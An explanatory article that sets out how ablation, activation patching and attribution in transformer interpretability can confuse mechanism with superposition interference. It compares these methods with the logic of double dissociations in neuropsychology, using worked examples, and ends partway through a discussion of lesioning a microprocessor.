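# Telling mechanism from interference in ablation and attribution evidence

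## What do ablation, patching and attribution measure, and what is interference?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its behaviour, to explain how the network turns an input into an output. Much of its evidence comes from deleting a part of the network, or overwriting it with values from another run, and observing how the output changes. If the network can no longer do some task, researchers take this as a sign that the part helped with the task. Neuropsychologists reason the same way from patients with brain damage, and they have long disagreed about when such reasoning is safe. Attribution methods, which take less compute, leave the network intact and estimate how much each part contributed to the output, often with calculus.

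### Components that add to a shared vector

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Each layer adds to these vectors using attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the model's probability for each possible next token.

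Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this architecture that most researchers in the field use. They call the running vector the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its own output, again through a matrix. The stream does no processing of its own, so its content at any depth is a plain sum:

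stream after layer n = token embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layers 1 to n

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, amounts to little more than multiplying by a number.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component's term and run the rest of the model. But the later terms depend on the earlier ones, so ablating a head in layer 3 removes its direct contribution to the logits and also changes the input to every later component.

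The same additive structure lets us describe how strongly two distant components connect. Multiplying the matrix through which the first writes to the stream by the matrix through which the second reads from it gives a virtual weight. This is the direct effect of the first on the second through the stream, however many layers lie between them.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Single neurons, the individual units of an MLP, often don't correspond to single features, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that attention heads have the same problem, and concludes that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture. Researchers therefore usually look for features as directions in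 the space of activations (the values that the network computes on a given input). If several features are active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A later component reads a feature by taking the inner product of this vector with the feature's direction.

This works well for some concepts and badly for others. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation and warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only place where the model represents that behaviour. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be one of several structures that affect refusal.

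The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of components and interactions by which the unmodified model produces it. A circuit is a researcher's description of a mechanism, listing the components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. A second head, at the final B, attends to that position and copies its token, C, as the prediction. This description is specific enough to test, for example by ablation.

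### Three features in two dimensions

Features in the residual stream have to share its dimensions because so many neurons write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this sharing in very small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover the list, by the rule

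x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, b is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, or sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Networks without the ReLU never did this.

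For three features of equal importance and equal sparsity in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, so each feature reads itself at full strength. The overlap between two features is their inner product:

- a · b = 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2
- a · c = 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (−√3/2) = −1/2
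- b · c = 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2

With the offset b of the formula set to zero, the network behaves as follows.

| Active features | Vector | Readings of a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b at strength 1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| a at 1, c at 0.4 | (0.8, −0.35) | 0.8, −0.7, −0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

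When only a is active, the overlap produces false readings of −1/2 for b and c, but the ReLU sets them to zero, so the recovered values are exactly right. When two features are active, the ReLU no longer removes all the errors. If a and b are equally strong, each reads at half its true strength, and a weak c reads as zero when a is strong. When all three are active at the same strength, all three readings are zero.

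Sparsity makes it worthwhile to represent the third feature. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, then only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. On the other 95%, the third feature causes no error. Five features in two dimensions are harder to fit, because neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively and a ReLU does not remove positive errors. In the 2022 experiments, the networks learned a slightly negative offset that removed the small false readings.

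The effect of a on c in the third row is interference, which is an effect of one feature or connection on another that exists only because they share dimensions, and that either doesn't help the model or harms it. The network's task is to return each feature unchanged, so nothing in the task relates a to c. Yet the virtual weight from a to c's output, an entry of the matrix WᵀW, is −1/2, and a reader who didn't know the task could mistake it for a rule that a suppresses c. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that putting features into superposition forces the weights between them into superposition as well.

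It is less certain how well the toy model describes large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. However, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides direct evidence from a small trained transformer. In that model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" straight to the output promotes "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any influence.

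### Ablation

To measure an effect, a researcher first picks a score M for the behaviour. A common choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Ablation then replaces the output of a component S with some fixed value r:

ablation effect = M(normal run) − M(run with S set to r)

In zero ablation r is zero, and in mean ablation it is the component's average output over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning to the network. If a head adds a constant vector that later layers depend on, zero ablation removes that vector along with whatever the head does for the task, while mean ablation keeps the vector.

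When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the information that the text is English and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating a component can hurt the answer by destroying any of this information, so the result doesn't show which information mattered.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching is a narrower test because the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and a corrupted prompt that replaces "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The procedure needs a run on the clean prompt, a run on the corrupted prompt, and a patched run that mixes the two.

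In the restoring direction, also called denoising, the patched run uses the corrupted prompt, with S's activation copied from the clean run:

restoring effect = [M(patched) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]

In the corrupting direction, or noising, the patched run uses the clean prompt, with S's activation copied from the corrupted run:

corrupting effect = [M(clean) − M(patched)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]

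The restoring and corrupting effects usually fall between 0 and 1. A restoring effect of 1 means the clean value of S was sufficient, in that setting, to bring back the clean answer. A corrupting effect of 1 means the clean value of S was necessary for the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that restoring components and corrupting them can identify different components. Suppose C produces the answer only if both A and B supply the right input. Restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C instead needs only one of the two inputs, restoring A is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting A has no effect because B still works. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss A and B in one of the two circuits.

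Patching also can detect only components whose activations differ between the prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can locate components that distinguish the two people. Components that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country" do the same thing in both runs, so swapping their activations changes nothing, however much the model relies on them.

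### Attribution as a linear estimate

Patching needs a separate run for every component it tests. Gradient attribution gets a score for all of them at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that yields the gradient of M with respect to every activation. For a component S with activation h and replacement value r,

attribution = (gradient of M with respect to h) · (h − r)

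This is the first term of a Taylor expansion of the effect of replacing h with r. It would be exact if M were linear between the two values. The triangle shows how attribution and ablation can differ when M isn't linear. In the third row of the table, a has strength 1 and c has strength 0.4. If M is the final output for c, its value is 0. Removing a raises it to 0.4, so the ablation effect of a is −0.4. The attribution is 0 because c's reading is below the ReLU's threshold, where a tiny change in a doesn't change the output.

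Other attribution methods first rebuild the model so that the effects add up exactly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a larger set of sparsely active features, then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on one prompt. The direct contribution of one feature to another is then the source feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight between them, plus similar terms for routes through attention heads. These scores are exact for the rebuilt and frozen model, but the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues test this by intervening on features in the original.

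### What an effect, or its absence, can mean

If ablating a component makes a model worse at some task, one explanation is that the component is part of the mechanism. In that case, it computes or carries something the model uses for the task, and the output gets worse because the model no longer has it.

The component may instead share dimensions with the mechanism. In the triangle, changing a shifts the readings of b and c, although neither depends on a in the task. Real components each carry many features, and an intervention on one feature can alter the others. The measured effect is then real and repeatable, but we can learn little from it about what the component is for. The effect can also be in the opposite direction, as when removing a improved the output for c.

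A third possibility is that the intervention itself caused the damage, by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. Patching from a natural prompt disturbs a model less, but the result still depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt it in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. One replaced the subject of a factual sentence with a similar subject, and the other added random noise to the subject's embedding. Both should reveal where the model recalls the fact, but the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

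Zhang and Nanda tested the smaller model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". One attention head in the first layer detects that "John” has occurred twice, which helps the model answer. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, this head appeared harmful on two of their three measures, and its usual attention pattern largely vanished. This did not happen when they swapped the names instead. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. But if noise can make a helpful head appear harmful, the results reflect side effects of the noise as well as how the model works.

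These explanations do not exclude one another, and a single score can contain some of each.

An ablation can have no effect because the component is irrelevant to the task or because other components compensate for its loss. In the circuit where C needs only one of A and B, ablating A changes nothing even if both are normally active. Some language models also have backup heads that do little in ordinary runs but take over when another head fails, a form of self-repair, so even a head that normally contributes most to the task can have an ablation score near zero.

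## What can be inferred from a double dissociation?

When damage to one part of a system makes one task worse, the result has too many possible explanations. Neuropsychologists have tried to narrow them down by comparing two tasks and two patients. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, one patient does normally on task I and badly on task II, and another patient shows the reverse. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the principle to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if each can be disrupted without the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear definition in 1955.

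### Teuber's argument

Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. This finding doesn't show that the brain does this task in the temporal lobes, because damage elsewhere might impair it too. It also doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because they might also serve other functions.

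Teuber took these doubts from the work of Karl Lashley, who had studied how brain damage affected what rats had learned. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that only damage to the area striata, a visual area of the cortex, made rats lose a habit of choosing by brightness. Destroying this area also abolished the habit of running a maze, but so did destroying any other area of the same size. Loss of sight did not explain the effect on the maze habit, because blinding trained rats left the habit intact, and destroying the area striata abolished it even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze. So when a lesion abolishes a habit, the habit may depend on that spot in particular, or it may depend on the whole cortex.

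Lashley also found that the same amount of brain damage disrupts some tasks more than others. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% did not affect a simpler maze habit. His colleague Jacobsen found that monkeys with damage to the frontal or parietal lobes could still open several simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches. Lashley concluded that a lesion can limit the complex functions of an area without disturbing its simpler ones.

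This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single dissociation. Suppose a patient with temporal-lobe damage has trouble telling objects apart by sight but not by touch. Touch may still use the temporal lobes and simply survive more damage, as the simple maze habit did. Teuber's solution was to look for another patient, with a lesion somewhere else, who has trouble with touch but not with sight. Let touch be task I and sight be task II, and call the patient with temporal-lobe damage A and the other B. In the reconstruction by Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, the results support three conclusions:

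- A fails the visual task, so vision depends on an area that includes A's lesion.
- B passes the visual task, so this area does not extend as far as B's lesion, as it would if vision depended on the whole cortex.
- B fails the touch task, so touch is not simply the sturdier of the two, and A's pattern needs some other explanation.

The same reasoning implies that B's lesion damaged an area needed for touch but not for vision. It doesn't establish that either area has only one function. For example, Teuber had no evidence on whether temporal-lobe damage affects the ability to tell sounds apart. He nevertheless wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", a phrase that later writers have often criticised. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically, though he thought the argument valuable in practice.

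### How HM and KF changed the theory of memory

In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, new information reaches long-term memory only through a short-term store. On this model, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs, and more.

The patient HM fitted the model well. Surgeons had removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* (2024) recounts that tests after the operation found no deficits in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but a severe loss of long-term memory. On a test of digit span, which measures how long a list of digits someone can repeat, he scored six forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory seemed intact. The operation might therefore have removed something that only long-term memory needs.

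The model did not allow for the opposite pattern, impaired short-term memory with normal long-term memory. In 1969, Warrington and Shallice described KF, a man with damage to the left parietal lobe from a head injury, who had profound difficulty repeating what he heard. Other researchers had attributed this kind of difficulty to memory without asking which kind of memory was impaired. Warrington and Shallice proposed that it was short-term memory. When given two digits, KF could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. But he learned pairs of words normally, which is a standard test of long-term memory. By his own account, Shallice told Warrington that this combination was theoretically impossible when she first suggested that KF had it.

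KF's results moved opinion towards models with another route into long-term memory, one that bypasses the store people use to repeat digits. These models can explain both patients. KF's results were the main reason for the change, because the old model could already explain HM's. A single dissociation can therefore be strong evidence against a theory if it goes in the direction the theory rules out. HM's results add evidence that KF's pattern doesn't arise just because tests of long-term memory are easier.

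A patient known as GR had a similar effect on theories of reading. The dominant theory was that readers convert print into sound and get the meaning from the sound. After a missile injury, GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He got none of the sounds of "guilty" right yet reached something close to its meaning, so there had to be a route from print to meaning that doesn't go through sound.

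Other patients have shown the same patterns as HM and KF. Baddeley (1984), in *The fractionation of human memory*, describes amnesic patients with a normal digit span, and patients with left-hemisphere damage who could repeat as few as two digits of a telephone number but had normal long-term memory. However, the evidence that an ability is spared depends on the tests used. HM repeated digits normally when nothing distracted him and the list was short enough. According to *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* (2018), some researchers argue that amnesic patients do have trouble with short-term tasks that rely on other functions of the hippocampus, such as spatial processing.

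### Modularity, subtractivity and universality

Teuber's definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who use patients to study the mind more than the brain, later dropped this requirement. They infer that the mind has separate components, wherever in the brain those may be. This inference depends on assumptions that Davies collects from the work of Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart.

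Modularity is the assumption that the normal mind consists of components that each contribute somewhat independently, like the units of a stereo system. If the mind had no such components, an injury could not remove one and leave the others.

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove or impair components and the connections between them, but can't add new ones. The undamaged components then go on working as before, as far as the damage allows. Caramazza calls this transparency. If KF's brain had grown a new route into long-term memory after his injury, his scores would reflect that route, and we couldn't use them to infer how other people remember. A patient can work around a problem without violating the assumption, by using old components in a new way, but the workaround can still raise the patient's score and hide the effect of the injury. In transformers the assumption can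 fail within a single run, as when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components and pathways, though some people's work better than others'. HM and KF were different people, so their results constrain a single theory only if their memories had the same structure before they were hurt. The assumption doesn't require their injuries to have been alike. Caramazza argued against averaging the scores of patients who share a diagnosis, because their injuries can differ. If one patient has lost one component and another has lost a different one, the average describes neither. Much of the field's evidence therefore comes from single cases. When researchers ablate two components of one trained network, both damaged versions come from the same weights, so they need to assume universality only if they extend the result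 to other networks.

### Resource artefacts

Even with all these assumptions in place, a double dissociation can arise from a single system, as Tim Shallice explained in a 1988 book. Suppose that both tasks depend on one system with a limited resource, such as attention or working memory, and that damage reduces this resource. Performance on a task never improves as the resource shrinks, but it can fall at a different rate for each task. A dissociation that arises this way is called a resource artefact.

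Here are invented scores for two patients, out of 100:

| Patient | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly damaged | 75% | 95 | 70 |
| Severely damaged | 30% | 10 | 30 |

Performance on task I stays near its maximum until much of the resource is gone, and then collapses. Performance on task II falls roughly in proportion to the loss. The mildly damaged patient scores 25 points higher on task I than on task II, and the severely damaged patient scores 20 points higher on task II than on task I. A researcher who compared the two scores within each patient would find a double dissociation and might infer two systems, even though one system produced all four scores.

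Bates and colleagues describe a similar pair of hypothetical patients, also with 75% and 30% of their capacity. They note that researchers often assume performance declines in proportion to capacity, although studies of attention and performance seldom find this. Performance on well-practised tasks commonly holds up for a long time and then drops sharply. Testing healthy people does not reveal these curves, because nearly all of them score close to the maximum.

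### Why a crossover rules out a single resource

Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. In the table, the mildly damaged patient outscores the severely damaged one on both tasks, as expected if they differ only in how much of the resource they have. In a crossover, each patient outscores the other on his or her own better task. The scores would cross over if the severely damaged patient had scored 90 on task II instead of 30.

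If having more of a resource never lowers a score, then a difference in how much of it patients A and B have cannot explain a crossover in their scores.

1. A scores higher than B on task I. If *a* were less than or equal to *b*, A could not score higher, so *a* must be greater than *b*.
2. B scores higher than A on task II. By the same reasoning, *b* must be greater than *a*.
3. Both cannot be true, so the two patients do not differ only in how much they have of one resource.

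The proof holds for curves of any shape, as long as neither falls when the resource grows. This is a natural assumption about patients, but less safe for neural networks, where removing something can improve the output. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, for example, removing feature a raised the reading of c.

The older definition of a double dissociation requires each patient's better score to fall within the normal range and the other score to fall below it. To rule out a single resource, the differences between the patients also have to be large enough to be reliable on both tasks. Suppose the normal range starts at 90, A scores 99 on task I and 88 on task II, and B scores 20 and 91. Both patients meet the definition, but B's lead on task II is only three points, which could be measurement error. If both have a true score of 90 on that task, because performance on it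 dips slightly after mild damage and then stays level as damage increases, a single resource would explain all four scores.

How unusual a patient's pair of scores is also depends on how strongly the two tasks correlate across patients. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people, Fred, whose scores on two measures are both fairly close to average, and Charlie, whose scores are both extreme. Charlie is the unusual one if the measures are unrelated. But if they correlate at 0.9, Charlie's scores may fit the usual pattern, while the gap between Fred's may be larger than almost anyone's. Such correlations are common in patients because the severity of an injury tends to shift all scores in the same direction.

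Bates and colleagues compared several definitions of a dissociation in two large groups of patients. One group was tested for language problems and the other for neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. The correlations between their pairs of measures ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. Methods that ignored the correlation could miss large numbers of dissociated patients, especially when it was high, and different methods identified different patients. Unreliable tests, by contrast, make false dissociations more likely because they lower the correlation between measures.

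### What a crossover leaves open

The simplest explanation of a crossover is that each task has its own system and each patient has damage to a different one. But the two tasks might also share most of their components, and the injuries might have hit the few they don't share.

It is even possible that both tasks use every component. Suppose there are only two modules, M1 and M2, and each task draws on both, but to different degrees:

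task I = 80 × M1 + 20 × M2

task II = 20 × M1 + 80 × M2

Here M1 and M2 stand for the fraction of each module that still works, so a healthy person scores 100 on both tasks. If patient A has lost three quarters of M2, A scores 85 on task I and 40 on task II. If patient B has lost three quarters of M1, B scores 40 and 85. The scores cross over even though both tasks depend on both modules. A crossover therefore shows that the patients differ in more than one respect, but not that any component is dedicated to a task. With dedicated modules, the less affected task wouldn't drop at all, whereas here it drops by 15 points, so a researcher would have to measure the smaller losses accurately to tell the two cases apart. Even a measured loss of 15 points wouldn't rule out dedicated modules, because real injuries often damage several neighbouring components at once.

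A double dissociation can occur in a system with no separate modules. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with scotomas, or blind spots, in different parts of the visual field. One patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. Their scores cross over completely, but the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map, so it makes little sense to call them separate systems. The crossover shows that different places in the map handle different inputs, and the boundary between "task I" and "task II" comes from the positions that the researcher chose to test.

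Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules only as the best available explanation, and that better explanations may turn up.

### Reversed association

A crossover rules out a single process only if more of that process never hurts performance on either task. Suppose a memory test shows people old and new words and asks whether they have seen each one before. Accepting the old words is one task, and rejecting the new ones is the other. People who are more willing to say "yes" will do better on the first task and worse on the second. Two people who differ only in this willingness will therefore show a crossover produced by a single process.

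Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test that handles such cases. They argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and that researchers should instead look for a reversed association. This is a relationship between two tasks that is not monotonic, which means that the scores rise together in one part of the data and move in opposite directions in another. The scores below would be an example:

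| Condition | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 35 |

Both scores rise from condition 1 to condition 2. From condition 2 to condition 3, the task I score continues to rise but the task II score falls.

The proof that a single process can't produce this is short. Suppose both tasks depend on one process p, so that t1 = g1(p) and t2 = g2(p), and suppose that each function is monotonic, so that it never changes direction. If both functions rise with p, or both fall, then the two scores can never move in opposite directions. If one rises and the other falls, the scores can never move in the same direction. A reversed association needs both kinds of movement, so at least one of the suppositions is false. In terms of derivatives,

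dt2/dt1 = (dt2/dp) × (dp/dt1)

and if neither factor on the right changes sign, the slope on the left can't change sign either.

Dunn and Kirsner went further and held that a reversed association can appear only if the underlying processes are functionally independent, so that neither one is a function of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, found a counterexample. Let process p1 take values from zero upwards, and let the other process depend on it completely:

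p2 = −p1²

Task I benefits equally from both processes:

t1 = p1 + p2 = p1 − p1²

All the relationships are monotonic. More of p1, with p2 held fixed, always raises t1, and so does more of p2 with p1 held fixed. As p1 grows, p2 always falls. (The negative values of p2 don't matter, because adding a constant to p2 would only shift t1.) Yet t1 rises until p1 reaches 0.5 and then falls. To complete the example, we can let task II depend on p1 alone, so that t2 = p1:

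| p1 | p2 | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second, and then t1 falls while t2 keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though p1 completely determines p2. Increasing p1 helps task I directly but also harms it by reducing p2, and the harm outweighs the benefit only at high values of p1.

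Kadlec and van Rooij then worked out which models are consistent with a reversed association under various assumptions. If each task uses only one process, and the relation between the processes is monotonic, a reversed association implies independent processes. But tasks that rely on a single process are probably rare. If tasks can share processes, inferring independence requires a much stronger assumption, that every function involved is monotonic in the same direction. Under that assumption, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process, so a reversed association isn't needed.

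Since p2 depends entirely on p1 in the counterexample, we could also leave p2 out and say that task I depends on p1 alone, through a function that rises and then falls. Dunn and Kirsner held that dependent processes can't be told apart from a single process. Kadlec and van Rooij reply that p1 and p2 are still different things, even if one determines the other. On either view, the data rule out a single process that affects each task in one direction only. We can't tell from the same scores whether a real process behaves like that.

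### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, drops the assumption of monotonicity. The researcher tests people on two tasks under many conditions and plots each condition as a point, with one task's score on each axis. If only one underlying quantity varies between the conditions, the points must lie on one curve, because each value of that quantity gives one pair of scores. The curve may rise, fall or turn back. If two quantities vary independently, the points can fill an area.

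Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, extended the mathematics to any number of tasks. If r parameters vary and the researcher measures at least r scores, the possible results form an r-dimensional space, provided that no two parameter settings give the same scores and that small changes in the parameters correspond to small changes in the scores, and vice versa. With two tasks, a researcher can distinguish one varying parameter from more than one. A third task also lets the researcher distinguish two from three or more. Points that don't fit on a single curve are stronger evidence for multiple parameters than points on a curve are for one, because a model with two varying parameters can also produce points that happen to lie on a curve.

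One of their examples shows why a change of direction isn't reliable evidence of a further process. In the generalized context model, people classify a new item by its similarity to examples they remember, and a parameter w is the share of attention they give to the item's first dimension (its length, say) rather than its second. Suppose one task can be solved from the first dimension alone and the other needs both equally. As w rises from 0 to 1, performance on the first-dimension task rises throughout, while performance on the other task rises until w is 0.5 and then falls. The scores show a reversed association even though only one parameter has changed.

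Many researchers assume monotonicity in state-trace analysis, mainly for statistical reasons. An experiment yields a limited number of points, so it is hard to tell one bent curve from two separate curves when some of the connecting points might be missing. If researchers assume that a single parameter always gives a monotonic curve, one reliable crossover is enough to reject a single-parameter explanation. But then data that fit one bent curve perfectly also count as evidence against a single parameter.

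#### Parameters are not systems

Some psychologists have used state-trace analysis to decide how many systems the mind has for a given kind of task. Ashby and Bamber argue that it can't do this, and they begin with a thought experiment about a cannon. A researcher varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and records how high the ball goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. With upward speed v, horizontal speed u and gravity g, and ignoring air resistance,

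height = v²/2g, time = 2v/g, distance = 2uv/g

The researcher varied three things, but they affect the results only through u and v, so the points lie on a surface and the analysis correctly finds two parameters. (Height and time both depend on v alone, so plotting only those two measures would give a single rising curve.) The number of processes is much less clear, because the plot doesn't favour any one of several descriptions. One person might count one process, since Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another might count two, with the powder and the weight of the ball setting the speed and the barrel setting the direction. A third might also count two, but mean the vertical motion, which gravity affects, and the horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

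Ashby and Bamber define a system formally. In a single-system model, any small change to a parameter affects performance on both tasks or neither. In a multiple-system model, some changes affect performance on only one. They prove that, with one exception, models of either kind can produce any plot that models of the other kind can.

Half of the proof uses a change of variables that is easy to follow. Suppose that task I has its own system, which gives a score x, and task II has its own system, which gives a score y. Now define two new parameters, the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y. The scores are then

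task I = (s + d)/2

task II = (s − d)/2

Changing s or d alone changes both scores, so this is a single-system model, and it predicts the same scores as before. In the earlier crossover, patient A scored 85 and 40, and patient B scored 40 and 85. Both patients have s = 125, and they differ only in d, which is 45 for A and −45 for B. The model therefore describes the crossover as a difference in the balance of one system, whose overall ability is the same in both patients, rather than as damage to separate systems. This may be psychologically implausible, but the plot is not evidence against it.

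The exception is a plot that contains a horizontal or vertical line, where performance on one task changes and performance on the other doesn't change at all. Single-system models are defined in a way that rules out such a line. But no experiment can distinguish a perfectly flat line from one with a tiny slope, and the definition also excludes any single system in which performance on one task has an exact plateau. Lashley's simple maze may have been such a task, since damage to as much as half the cortex didn't affect performance on it.

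Ashby and Bamber allow that someone might find another definition of a system for which the analysis would be informative. They also point out that scores forming a monotonic curve rule out a crossover but are compatible with any number of single dissociations. In 2019, Stephens and colleagues reanalyzed 28 studies of how people learn categories, which had reported dissociations between two kinds of learning. They found monotonic curves in almost all the studies, and concluded that many of the dissociations disappear under stricter criteria. But all 28 studies had tested predictions of single dissociations, which a monotonic curve can't rule out.

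A crossover doesn't show how many systems there are either. The generalized context model, which psychologists on both sides of this dispute regard as a single system, can produce a crossover if two of its parameters vary. Researchers have also known since the 1990s that damage to a single artificial network can produce one.

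## Can a system without separate modules produce a double dissociation?

A crossover shows that two damaged systems differ in more than one way. To infer separate modules from it, a researcher must also assume that a system without them would rarely show the same pattern. Psychologists have challenged this assumption with everyday examples and by damaging machines and artificial neural networks whose workings they could inspect.

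### Allergies, blisters and backup strategies

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), gives an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same system digests both foods, and only some small chemical steps differ. But if we knew only which foods people could tolerate, we might infer that prawns and peanuts are digested by separate systems.

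The allergies show that a large dissociation can occur without a large difference in machinery. The size of a deficit indicates how much the task depends on the damaged part, not how much of the system serves only that task.

Chater's next example lacks even the small special components that a defender of the inference could point to in the case of prawns and peanuts. A javelin thrower and a shot putter both get blisters from too much practice. Each can still do the other's event, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. If we could see only the javelins and shots in flight, we might infer two motor systems. But both events use essentially the whole motor system, and even the blistered patches of skin may play some part in both. The events differ only in how hard they press on each patch, much as the two tasks in the earlier formula differed in how heavily they relied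 on modules M1 and M2.

A crossover can occur even if both tasks normally use each component equally. Suppose that people normally write on a blackboard and pick fruit while standing up and using their right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write properly, but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair, but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, so this crossover comes entirely from what people can do after an injury. It also satisfies the assumption of subtractivity, because both people use limbs they already had. A similar crossover could occur in a transformer if backup heads existed for some tasks and not for others.

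Chater thinks brain imaging has the same problem, because two tasks may produce activity in different places even if they share all their mechanisms and differ only in how much they use some of them.

### Lesions in machines of known design

Dissociations can suggest modules where there are none, as in the examples so far, but they can also fail to reveal modules that a system does have. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system and compared the results with its real structure. They concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules, and that researchers need data about the brain itself to find them.

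In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a similar test on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

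| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |
| One or two games stopped | 385 |

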